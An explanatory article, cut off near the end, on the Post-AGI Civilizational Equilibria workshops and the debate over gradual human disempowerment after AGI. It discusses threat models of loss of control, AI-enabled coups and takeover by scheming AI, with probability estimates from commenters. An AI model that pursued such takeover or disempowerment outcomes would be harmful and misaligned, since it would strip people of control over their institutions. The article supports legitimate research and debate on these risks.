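# How the AI safety community received the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop

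## What was the workshop, and what did it ask?

The Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop was a one-day meeting of researchers and policy specialists on 14 July 2025. Its subject was the position of humans in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. The organisers wanted to know whether any arrangement of society could both survive the arrival of AGI and be good for humans. Attendees and readers later wrote about the meeting mostly on personal websites and on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where many people working on risks from advanced AI publish.

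Much of the research on those risks concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The workshop's organisers were more interested in what could go wrong even if alignment succeeds.

A civilizational equilibrium is a state of society that persists because the main forces acting on it hold it in place. It need not be pleasant. In an arms race, every country might prefer general disarmament, but no country gains by disarming alone, so the race continues. A good arrangement is not an equilibrium if enough of the people or states in it would do better by leaving. In their LessWrong announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers said they aimed to learn what roles humans could play after AGI and which positive equilibria, "if any", are stable.

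### The argument behind the workshop

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title is their term for the gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover. Four of the six later organised the workshop. In *Position*, a version for a machine learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast this process with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety writers more often discuss.

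The argument starts from the observation that large institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, led a team on alignment evaluations at the AI company Anthropic until October 2024. In a January 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth, and that AI could change this.

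In an invented example, a state collects 100 units of tax, 70 of them from wages. A schooling programme costs 10 units and raises wages by a fifth, which brings in another 14, so the programme pays for itself. Now suppose that automated firms do most of the work, and only 5 of the state's 100 units come from wages. The same programme, with the same effect on wages, still costs 10 units but brings in only 1. Ministers may keep it out of decency, or because the law requires it or voters demand it, but they no longer have a fiscal reason to. A rival state that spends the 10 units on data centres will probably grow faster. All of this can happen while the AI systems in the tax office and in the firms do exactly what their operators ask.

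Economists commonly respond to the economic part of the argument by pointing out that there is no fixed number of jobs, and that under comparative advantage there should always be some wage at which hiring a human is profitable. Duvenaud accepts both points but answers that hiring people may not be worth the trouble, because next to machines they will look slow and unreliable, much as a twelve-year-old does to an employer today, even one willing to work for a dollar an hour. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, thought mass unemployment might take a long time to arrive, but expected that machines would eventually do the work for less than it costs to feed a person. Investors would then have little reason to put money into universities and other training for humans. Employers who would rather keep people on also come under pressure, because a hospital that insists on a human surgeon when a machine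 is safer will look reckless.

If most citizens lose their work and live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, the main way for any group to become richer would be to campaign for a larger payment. Duvenaud expects that to make politics unstable. Governments that limit their citizens' influence would have an advantage over those that do not.

The cultural part, which Duvenaud credits to Kulveit, is about how norms and ideas spread and compete. In the past, groups with sufficiently harmful norms tended to die out or adopt another group's. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. He thinks wealth and a single global culture have already weakened this check. With AI, he expects machines to produce their own culture and pass it to one another, and people to get more and more of their ideas from conversations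 with machines. Wiblin called this the most original of the three mechanisms and possibly the hardest to understand. It is also the least specified, with no account of which norms would spread or how fast.

Wiblin also asked why loyal AI advisers would not warn everybody in time. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope but gave two reasons for doubt. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. Governments also may not let citizens have AI systems that would help them organise an effective protest, leaving them with weaker, restricted versions. He said it was "not at all clear" whether better advice would outweigh stronger competitive pressure. The argument describes how things could go wrong without estimating how likely that is. It also relies on a reading of history in which citizens owe their rights mainly to their economic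 usefulness. Anyone who thinks that constitutions and political movements help secure rights independently of economic usefulness will find the conclusion weaker.

Harm of this kind is a structural risk, meaning that it arises from incentives and competition among many actors rather than from a single faulty or malicious system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by their features, classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It describes small disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. Kulveit and his co-authors think ordinary competition could be enough without such an event. Duvenaud, however, told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course in real life is a period of gradual weakening followed by a coup or some other fast loss of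 control. Because there is no single system to repair, much of the work of prevention moves to how societies adopt AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

All of this assumes that AI keeps getting better. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and his colleagues as a main target, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these scenarios share.

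### The meeting of 14 July 2025

Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised the workshop, according to an attendee's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025). The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society at the University of Toronto, where Duvenaud is co-chair, supported it. *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, a recap on the institute's website, describes the participants as a "highly curated mix" from academia, industry, government, philanthropy and research organisations. People who wanted to attend filled in an expression of interest form. Because the participants were selected, their later comments are not a representative sample of opinion in AI safety.

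The Post-AGI workshop was most likely a separate event that its organisers timed to coincide with the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), although Schaeffer's title places it "at ICML 2025". ICML, one of the field's main annual conferences, ran in Vancouver from 13 to 19 July that year, and its proceedings included the organisers' position paper. Smith (2025) reported beforehand, in *What's on the programme at #ICML2025?*, that the conference had scheduled tutorials for 14 July, the day of the Post-AGI workshop, and its own workshops for 18 and 19 July. ICML did host some workshops on the 14th, such as LatinX in AI, but these were meetings for affinity groups. The organisers used the same arrangement for their second workshop in December 2025, telling applicants that it was separate from NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, and didn't require a conference ticket.

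### The questions in the announcement

The announcement drew on political theory, economics, history, mechanism design (the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested parties to a good result) and cooperative AI, among other fields. It set five questions for discussion, in substance these:

- If every AI were aligned with a single human, would that be enough to solve global coordination problems?
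- Will agency, the capacity to pursue goals, operate at ever larger scales, at several scales at once, or in some other way?
- Could future civilisations settle into several quite different states?
- Do Malthusian conditions make it hard to preserve unusual values that bring no competitive advantage?
- What evidence could show which path the world is on?

The first question restates the thesis of *Gradual Disempowerment* as an open question. For example, if every boat owner in a fishing ground has a perfectly loyal AI adviser, each adviser may correctly report that its owner will lose money by holding back while the others keep fishing. The owners then all keep fishing until the fish run out. If the advisers can also negotiate and enforce a quota, the fish survive. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether alignment also makes binding agreements possible or only makes each party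 better at pursuing its own interest. If the answer to the first question is yes, much of the worry about gradual disempowerment goes away.

The second question is who or what will be acting. A company already pursues goals that none of its employees holds personally, and a state contains many companies. The announcement lists this subject among its fields as "hierarchical agency". If AI makes large organisations much better at acting as units, individuals may have less influence within them, even if everyone has an AI assistant that obeys them.

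The organisers took the phrase "basins of attraction" in their third question from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A ball placed on hilly ground rolls to the bottom of the valley it starts in, and the basin is the whole area from which it would reach that same bottom. If civilisation has only one basin, early decisions affect how it reaches its long-run outcome but don't change that outcome. If there are several, a modest push at the right time could decide the outcome.

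Under Malthusian conditions, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, a population grows until its members have barely enough to live on. Digital workers that can copy themselves might quickly bring such conditions back. Anyone who spent resources on art, ritual or rest would then be at a disadvantage against less scrupulous competitors who did not.

The announcement calls all five questions "empirical", but the word fits the fifth best. The other four concern societies that do not exist yet, and the speakers mostly approached them through history, game theory and scenarios.

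### The programme

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's recap and Duvenaud's LessWrong write-up from the following month, *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, both list thirteen talks. The recordings of the two keynotes last 29 and 23 minutes. Ten of the other eleven last eight minutes or less, which left those speakers little time to defend the ideas they presented.

The first theme was competition. Joe Carlsmith's keynote asked whether good values can survive it, and Morgan MacInnes and Liam Patell disagreed over whether rivalry between states must erode their citizens' welfare. In the other keynote, AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ enormously in power and intelligence, so the aim should be "healthy asymmetric" relations like those between parent and child. Schaeffer missed the talk but heard some of the discussion, in which someone asked how to get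 love and care started. Ngo replied that an earlier version of his vision had been an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents counted, and that fitting modern egalitarianism into it still needed a lot of work.

Several speakers discussed who would hold wealth and power. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which works to prepare society for economic disruption from AI, presented scenarios for where wealth might concentrate. The scenarios differed in whether AI augments or replaces human labour and whether access to it is open or restricted, and she was working with the forecasting platform Metaculus on predictions. Fazl Barez of Oxford asked which AI capabilities strengthen states and which strengthen citizens. He listed four politically dangerous features: mass data collection, decisions that nobody can inspect, decisions with no human involved, and operation too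 fast for democratic oversight. Stephen Casper of MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute discussed practices that could reduce the danger from very capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, once they have spread widely.

Another group of talks concerned the values that AI systems and their users pick up from each other. Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed flooding the internet with examples of AI systems acting on good values. Language models learn from text on the web, so later models would absorb these examples by default. Duvenaud compared the idea to reading moral fables to children. Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University gave one of the few empirical talks, on feedback loops in which a model's output influences what people write and believe, and their writing then influences models. Such a loop could end in value lock-in,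 where later reflection can no longer change a set of beliefs or values.

Three speakers spoke about institutions. Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute argued that alignment must cover the organisations that build and deploy AI as well as the systems themselves. He also described the practical problems of specifying human values through written instructions or ranked preferences. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation discussed how to upgrade democratic institutions, for instance with AI delegates that act for citizens. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, treated corporations as a test case, because societies have long tried to keep them working for the public good. An audience member suggested also studying how companies drift from their shareholders' interests and what people have done to stop it.

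Beatrice Erkers of the Existential Hope project described two near-term futures. In one, countries and companies coordinate to limit autonomous AI and keep AI as a tool. The other relies on decentralised development of technology, an approach its supporters call d/acc.

The organisers posted recordings of the talks online. They held the second workshop, called Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance, in San Diego on 3 December 2025. They returned to the original name for the third, held at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, on 23 and 24 May 2026.

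## How far have the workshops helped build a research field?

The organisers wanted the workshops to start a research field as well as host talks. After the first meeting, Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that people from different disciplines needed to work out where they disagreed and "begin building a new field of research". *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) later listed nurturing "the field of post-AGI research" among the goals of the second. Post-AGI research is the study of how economies, governments and cultures could work after AGI, and what to do about it now. Accounts of the first two meetings suggest that it was short of people employed to answer its questions and of claims precise enough for others to test, both of which an established field usually has.

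### Duvenaud's verdict on the first workshop

Duvenaud ended his August 2025 write-up, *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, with his personal takeaways. He liked historical parallels because they help people think about the future in "near mode", as concretely as they think about next week's plans. He wrote that the world will change massively, but that the main forces acting on it are not a total mystery.

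He wished the organisers had pushed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even ones that sound implausible. He thought experts speculate too little, maybe because speculation looks amateurish. Explicit guesses would also have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking still is.

Schaeffer's notes on Morgan MacInnes's talk give an idea of what he was missing. MacInnes argued that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies, so competition selects among institutions. If competition is strong enough, even a technology that looks harmless can lower welfare by giving an advantage to institutions that limit it. Schaeffer wrote that he couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong".

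His difficulty probably comes from the words "strong enough". If they only mean "strong enough for this to happen", the claim is true by definition. If they mean any serious rivalry between states, every country that expanded its citizens' rights during an arms race is a counterexample. Liam Patell's reply came closer to a testable claim because it named a condition under which there is an equilibrium that maintains welfare, namely that only two states compete.

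Duvenaud's most pessimistic takeaway was that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. He did not think doom was obvious, but the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold", and he had doubts about whether they would hold. In an interview with Wiblin on 21 August 2025, five weeks after the workshop, he gave the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Its members owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Humans who own a machine economy they neither run nor understand could end up in a similar position. He conceded that people might keep some small rent forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of his story. He put the chance that much of what humanity values will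 be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%.

He had hoped the workshop would make more people realise that there is no plan, but worried that it would instead make it seem as if experts were calmly handling the situation. He thought a conference on the theme "there is no plan, should we freak out more?" would be neither productive nor popular, and he asked readers for advice on getting around this. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's recap quoted his worry but left out his blunt description of the best available plan.

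### The written response

Duvenaud's write-up drew only two or three comments, one of which just called the talks fascinating. In the longest, a reader suspected that no better plan exists under the alignment targets developers now use, since these probably lead to a future without work in which only capital matters. The reader suggested tying people's access to AI capabilities to something other than money, but admitted that such a rule would be hard to implement or even agree on. The reader also engaged in the kind of specific forecasting Duvenaud had asked for, saying that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, may have neglected how AI systems interact with rivals and the government.

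Before the first meeting, the organisers had also tried to start a discussion by asking readers of *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* to answer the workshop's five questions in the comments, apparently without result. The only comment on the announcement of the second workshop was that San Diego was an appropriate place because Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, had spent most of his life there.

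That announcement scored 43 points on LessWrong, which adds up readers' votes and gives more weight to those of established users. The site's most popular posts score several hundred. Apart from the organisers' announcement, one later post and two comments elsewhere on the site linked to Duvenaud's write-up.

These small numbers are poor evidence that the community rejected the workshops. None of the replies disputed that the subject deserves study. Notices of an invitation-only event and lists of short talks give readers little to argue with, and a low score can mean that few people saw the post. Friendly comments from a few readers don't amount to an endorsement either.

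Some of the discussion took place elsewhere. Schaeffer published his notes on his own website. After the second workshop, Dan MacKinlay, another attendee, wrote about it on his, and Carl Feynman posted a reaction on X. Speakers sometimes published their talks separately. Beren Millidge (2026) reproduced his San Diego talk in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* and thanked the organisers for producing and editing the transcript. A young field needs texts that others can quote and criticise, and publishing talks helps to provide them.

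### Verdicts on the San Diego workshop

Raymond Douglas, who helped organise both meetings, published his reflections on Twitter and then LessWrong a week after the second. He wrote that nobody yet had good answers to how the world could be nice for humans after AGI. But he felt that, compared with the July meeting, participants were starting to converge on some useful perspectives and ways of attacking the problem.

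Douglas gave a few examples. One was that a universal basic income for the whole world would be enormously expensive, which a reader disputed. Another, from Beren Millidge, was that humans share many of their values with other animals. The economist Anton Korinek recommended talking about relative prices instead of lower costs. For example, if AI makes manufactured goods and most services far cheaper while land stays scarce, a family that owns no land may be able to afford plenty of other things but not a place to live. Douglas thought Korinek's point was important but admitted that he could not fully reconstruct the reasoning.

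These framings are helpful, and a field needs some shared ones. But they are still far from results, and Douglas, as an organiser, had reason to look for progress. He described a thoughtful and surprisingly diverse crowd, in which some thought alignment was easy and others hoped the discussion would help halt AGI completely. He also thought the questions reached well beyond economics, to the nature of ideological progress and even the physics of multi-planet civilisations.

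Douglas noticed that people seemed to become less pessimistic mainly when they saw others working hard on the problem, and more pessimistic mainly when they thought about it themselves. He found this odd and wondered whether it came from who had chosen to attend.

A commenter who had not attended found the first half very surprising. The commenter's impression was that people had become more hopeful because events suggested that the problem had been easy all along or that the world had been lucky. On this view, seeing hard work should reassure people only if they had expected less of it and effort strongly affects success.

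The commenter and Douglas could both be right, since the commenter is talking about what should change people's minds and Douglas is describing what did at one gathering. If Douglas is right, Duvenaud's fear that outsiders would mistake a gathering of experts for a solution looks well founded. Even some of the participants seem to have taken comfort from the gathering, though nobody there had a good answer.

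Another attendee was less impressed than Douglas, and found fairly little specific, technical discussion of the economics and politics of life after AGI. The attendee thought this was mostly because nobody has the job of thinking about these questions, and only partly because they are hard, but was not sure what to change.

How much funding can help build the field depends on whether that diagnosis is right. If the trouble is mainly a lack of jobs, research posts and grants should produce better work fairly soon, but if the questions are simply too hard or too far from any evidence, the same funding will mostly produce more speculation. "Nobody's job" is a slight exaggeration, since Korinek, at the University of Virginia, and Anna Yelizarova, at the Windfall Trust, both work on the economics of transformative AI. But few people have the job of combining the economics, politics and culture,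 which is the purpose of the workshops.

### How the programme widened

| Workshop | Announced focus | Some of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Roles for humans after AGI, and which positive equilibria are stable | "Can Goodness Compete?"; "Evolutionary Game Theory and the Structure of States" |
| December 2025 | Economics, culture and governance after AGI | "What would UBI actually entail?"; "Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control" |
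| May 2026 | Political economy, the role of AI, and cultural and moral change | "Post-AGI Statecraft"; "AGI and Military Strategic Instability"; "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI" |

The second programme was more practical than the first. In July, Yelizarova had presented broad scenarios for where wealth might end up. In December, she was due to speak on what a universal basic income would involve. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic was to discuss when AI replaces workers and when it assists them. Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, promised "concrete mechanisms". The organisers also set aside time for breakout discussions and one-to-one conversations.

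*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* also stated two assumptions, that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control or align advanced AI. These usefully narrowed the subject, because speakers could discuss jobs, art or government without first settling whether a misaligned system would take over. Douglas's account of the crowd shows that not everyone who came accepted the second assumption.

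The third workshop's announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, focused more on AI systems themselves. The organisers asked how such systems will think about themselves, what it would be like for them to act independently in the economy, and whether there are "convergent notions of 'goodness'" that would apply to digital beings. Michael Muthukrishna was to speak on cultural evolution and alignment. Paul Christiano's talk was titled "A typical, reasonably-good future", which sounds like an attempt to describe the positive trajectory that Duvenaud had found missing. David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, was to talk about how a pause on AGI would work, which is relevant because a society may still be able to decide whether to enter the post-AGI world at all.

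The three programmes name 31 different speakers, and only Yelizarova appears twice. Bringing in new people each time adds breadth but limits continuity, and a field also develops when the same people return with better versions of their earlier arguments. Neither the organisers nor the participants seem to have published an account of the May meeting comparable to Duvenaud's or Douglas's, so it is hard to tell whether the convergence Douglas saw in December continued.

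### Other research on life after AGI

Duvenaud has also made the case for the field outside the workshops. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, interviewed him for its podcast, and the episode includes a chapter of more than nine minutes called "Building post-AGI studies". In his interview with Wiblin, he said the research was still in its "beta" stage and described several projects that might advance it.

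One of them would use historical language models to improve forecasting. Researchers would train a model only on text written before some date, say 1950, and have it forecast the next decade. Since they know what happened, they could score the forecasts and improve the method. They could then apply the same method to a current model to forecast the likely effects of a particular government policy. This would be one way to get the precise hypotheses that the first workshop lacked. However, a good score on the 1950s would not guarantee a good forecast for a world with AGI, and nobody can check a prediction about a policy that no government has tried.

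Another proposal is a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing. It bears directly on the first announcement's question about what evidence could show which path the world is on. Choosing what to count will be the hard part. The share of national income paid as wages, for instance, is easy to measure but could fall in a country whose citizens still firmly control their government. The share of official decisions that people leave to AI is closer to what matters, but a minister who signs whatever the AI recommends would still be counted as a human decision-maker.

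Some measurement has already begun on a smaller scale. In 2026 researchers published what they described as the first large-scale analysis of potentially disempowering patterns in real conversations with AI assistants. They were interested in the growing use of assistants for personal matters such as relationships and emotions. The study has the advantage of using observed behaviour, but it covers only part of what *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, because a person can lose some independence of judgement by relying on an assistant without any change in the economy or the state.

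Some work on life after AGI began independently of the workshops. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a long series of essays on how to improve futures in which humanity survives, came out in August 2025, only a month after the first workshop. MacAskill and the workshop organisers were evidently responding to the same gap in research that concentrated on avoiding catastrophe.

The Foresight Institute's *After AGI* workshop, a side event to the 2026 ICML conference in Seoul, had a more hopeful starting point: the visions of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who have written of a century of biology compressed into a decade, massive shared prosperity and the end of all disease. About 50 researchers were to discuss the obstacles to making those capabilities benefit everyone, under the headings of scientific infrastructure, democratic voice, distribution and vision. They would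 then vote on how urgent, tractable and neglected each proposed direction was. Foresight would publish the results as a "gap map" and could connect promising ideas with funders. If the "nobody's job" diagnosis is right, connecting ideas with funders may be the most valuable step. Foresight lists the event under Existential Hope, the project that Beatrice Erkers represented at the first Post-AGI workshop. This connects the people involved, but it isn't evidence that one event led to the other.

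The *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* has a similar name to the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria series, but a different purpose and no organisers in common. It took place in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026 as part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. Its organisers, who abbreviate the name to P-AGI, asked which research will remain relevant once AGI is widely available, how human insight can keep up with automated research, and what will count as a scientific contribution when machines produce knowledge. They issued a call for papers and published the accepted ones, whereas the civilizational workshops centred on invited talks and discussion.

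The question of what to aim for remains open. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the EA Forum, reports that it has received comparatively little attention, partly because people agree more easily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as flourishing. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts the existing proposals into five overlapping groups:

- Material abundance and better tools for bargaining make cooperation more attractive than conflict.
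- Different communities live by their own values, and anyone may leave.
- Humanity postpones permanent choices until it understands more.
- Humans settle with their AI successors for a limited share of the universe.
- AI systems work out what people would want on reflection and bring it about.

These proposals describe many possible futures, but they tend to lack a theory of transition, an account of how the world gets there from here. The first group shows why this matters. Once everyone is rich, fighting over a slightly larger share may make little sense. Before then, while AI is advancing quickly and the tools for cooperation are unfinished, a state or company could gain a great deal by seizing a lead. The survey suggests that this period may be the most dangerous. Duvenaud also complained about missing trajectories, so the survey gives his impression some independent support.

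By late 2026 the subject had reached a wider public. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) introduced gradual disempowerment to a national audience, quoting a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". The reporter held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that pays for news coverage of AI, so the article is only weak evidence that editors were looking for the topic. A month later, Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) argued that even optimistic visions of the post-AGI future leave little room for human self-determination. Someone building AI at one of the large companies had told her he saw no option for humanity except permanent rule by a machine, which he hoped would be benevolent. He said he did not prefer this outcome, but he feared extinction more. After three weeks in San Francisco, she had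 learned that this view was not unusual there.

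## Do gradual risks need separate work if AI can be aligned?

A commenter on Douglas's LessWrong post thought that a well-aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human or human organisation, would solve the problems the workshops address. In the commenter's view, the only question once ASI exists is whether it is aligned, or at least obeys a good person. If so, "It takes care of the rest." The commenter considered most other worries understandable failures of imagination.

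The objection is strong. Sharing wealth and redesigning institutions are hard partly because people can't foresee the consequences of their choices or trust each other to keep agreements. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish could design a better tax system or treaty than any workshop could, and could probably enforce it too. On this view, work on post-AGI institutions takes time away from alignment, on which everything else depends.

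The commenter acknowledged that this approach means accepting a benevolent sovereign. They found balances of power more appealing, but doubted that anyone could keep them stable even during AI takeoff. They conceded that the period between AGI and ASI would be tricky even with alignment solved, and suggested getting through it fast. But many of the concerns raised at the workshops are about that period, and rushing through it would leave less time to check that the alignment had worked.

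### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had earlier made a more careful version of the objection in the LessWrong thread on *Gradual Disempowerment*. His version does not depend on a sovereign. He doubted that the failure described in the paper was plausible if developers could make each AI system do what they intended, at little extra cost compared with an unaligned system. He worried that some people would use AI to seize power over others, but considered this a different danger with different remedies.

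In his reply, Duvenaud restated the point that an AI truly aligned with one person would find a way to help that person avoid traps in which competition pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants. Although Greenblatt had said he hadn't read the paper in detail, Duvenaud defended his comment as "an obvious objection that we didn't directly address in the paper".

Others in the thread drew on an older argument by Paul Christiano, who later spoke at the third workshop. He argued that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, so they should keep roughly the share they started with. Suppose an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on long-term influence, while humans have 99% and spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI then ends up with 1 part in 10.9, or about 9% of the influence, which is a one-time loss for humans. A commenter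 extended this argument to people who ignore their AI advisers. If only 1% of people listened properly, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold without disappearing, though the other 99% of people might have little of what remained.

Another commenter thought that power ending up with a few people, or with a misaligned AI, was more likely than humans gradually losing it in the way the paper describes. One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment was conceivable without an AI takeover. The commenter was not persuaded, and asked for a simple story in which every step seemed plausible and no human ended up with power. The commenter wanted to know how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the state built gold statues of AI gods.

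Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* sided with Greenblatt and called gradual disempowerment a problem, "but not really an existential threat by itself". The commenter argued that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if a billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone who didn't share his ideology, so long as the AI systems still took his orders. Most readers would probably call that a catastrophe, and if it could happen with aligned AI, there is plenty left to work on after alignment.

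### Duvenaud's reply

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud described a case where the objection would hold. If everyone received the same large jump in AI capability on the same day, asked what to do for the good of humanity and then did it, he would expect really good outcomes. But he thinks AI will spread gradually, roughly in line with the power people already have, and that competition will keep most people using it for their own interests.

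So it matters whom the AI obeys. Duvenaud came to the subject partly by asking people at AI companies how an aligned AGI would end up running a country. He expected the government to demand a version that never refuses an order. In a LessWrong comment, he imagined a government using a slightly superhuman AGI internally. Some officials want its constitution, the written principles it follows, to put world peace first, and others want it to favor domestic interests. Factions keep editing the text until the system mostly serves the growth of one power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalized. The AGI could faithfully follow every version of its instructions throughout.

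One of the paper's authors made the related point in another thread that AI systems inside an institution will probably serve the institution's interests, which may differ from those of the people nominally in charge. British officials, for example, do many things in the name of a king who did not decide on them. The reader who doubted that any better plan exists under current alignment targets would presumably agree that obedience is not enough. Aligning AI more accurately to those targets won't help if they lead to a world where only capital matters.

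Duvenaud thought people might only get AI that is truly loyal to them if they physically own it, which made him more supportive of open-source models. He was also very worried about bioweapons, and expected governments to use that danger to justify more control than it requires. He said he would substantially lower his estimate of the probability of doom if a technical fix blocked terrorism and violent power grabs but left open models otherwise loyal to their users.

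People also need leverage during the transition, because a good adviser is of limited use to someone with nothing to bargain with. Duvenaud's example was the Canadian truckers who protested a pandemic vaccine requirement by driving to the capital and honking for weeks. Once trucks drive themselves, nobody will be able to protest that way. Coups would also become easier, because a robot army may answer to a few administrators. Today a plotter has to persuade many soldiers, and a citizen who hears of a new president on the radio can phone a soldier to check.

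He supported this with a story from political scientist Allan Dafoe, in which Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed them. Elites resisted, but military competition forced them to accept it. If competition once pushed states to invest in their citizens, it could later push them to stop. Wiblin was not sure the pressure would be strong enough. He doubted that Britain would cancel elections as soon as its workers became unnecessary, and thought people who still had wealth would defend their rights. Duvenaud agreed that support for democracy would more likely fade over time.

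Wiblin's own comparison of two oil states gives his view some support. The Saudi government relies largely on oil revenue and allows its people little political freedom, while Norway's government has shared the oil wealth with its people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so good institutions can apparently survive when the state comes to depend less on its workers. That is a reason to be less pessimistic, but also to work on institutions before the AI transition.

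Even people with loyal AI and some leverage have to deal with everybody else. Duvenaud wrote that the crux for him is whether collective action problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had an AGI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might rush to make binding threats first so that the others have to back down. A state with a less sophisticated diplomat might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out in the end.

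Duvenaud also imagined monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a city. Some have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests, but other humans care only about growth and get richer faster. The government taxes the forest, companies bid for it, and eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land and go broke paying rent. He invited readers to say where the analogy fails. One weak point is that humans would enter the transition owning nearly everything and writing the rules, whereas the monkeys never wrote the city's laws.

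Duvenaud thinks humanity might be fine if coordination is easy. If it is hard, people could foresee a bad outcome and still fail to avoid it. Wiblin suggested that AI might make coordination easier, for example if China and the United States could both inspect an AI system, confirm that it had no secret loyalties and let it enforce a treaty between them. Duvenaud agreed that coordination will improve, but asked whether human influence will last long enough to steer it. He pointed out that the founders of several AI companies believed AI was an existential risk and still failed to coordinate with each other. However, they had no superhuman advisers, so their failure is weak evidence about whether people with such advisers could coordinate.

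Duvenaud and Greenblatt disagree less than it first appears in the thread. Duvenaud granted that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be sufficient. They still disagree about how hard coordination would be, which nobody has measured.

### How much effort it deserves

Duvenaud has suggested that gradual disempowerment may be a subset or extension of the alignment problem, since aligned AI systems will at some point start working on it for their owners. He also thinks work on the two problems may need somewhat different skills, in which case they need not compete for the same people. In the interview he said that ordinary research on loss of control is still massively underfunded, and that work on aligning civilisation is even more underfunded relative to its importance, though it is much harder to make progress on.

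*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives gradual risks lower priority, with a guess that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, on the grounds that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI could do better and even increase people's effective control. A participant in the LessWrong thread on the original paper instead put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power at about 40%, and of a takeover by scheming AI at 20%, or 10% after precautions. Some of the difference may be because this participant grouped concentration of power with gradual disempowerment, while *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* groups it with the more likely risks.

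*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also raises the possibility of dealing with the problems as they emerge. That would avoid a lot of speculative work, but people would have to notice the problems while they still have the power to respond.

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) went on to recommend requiring AI developers to give other companies deep access to their models, including the means to retrain them. Users could then choose who aligns their AI, without developers having to release the models for anyone to download. This is technical work, but it addresses whom AI obeys, which better alignment of a single system would leave open.

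### What would a global basic income cost?

Douglas, crediting Yelizarova, had said that a proper global universal basic income (UBI) would be enormously expensive. A commenter disagreed, arguing that after ASI, even 1% of AI companies would be enough to give everyone on Earth a much better life. With AGI alone, the commenter added, physical labour might already be ten times cheaper and cognitive labour a thousand times cheaper.

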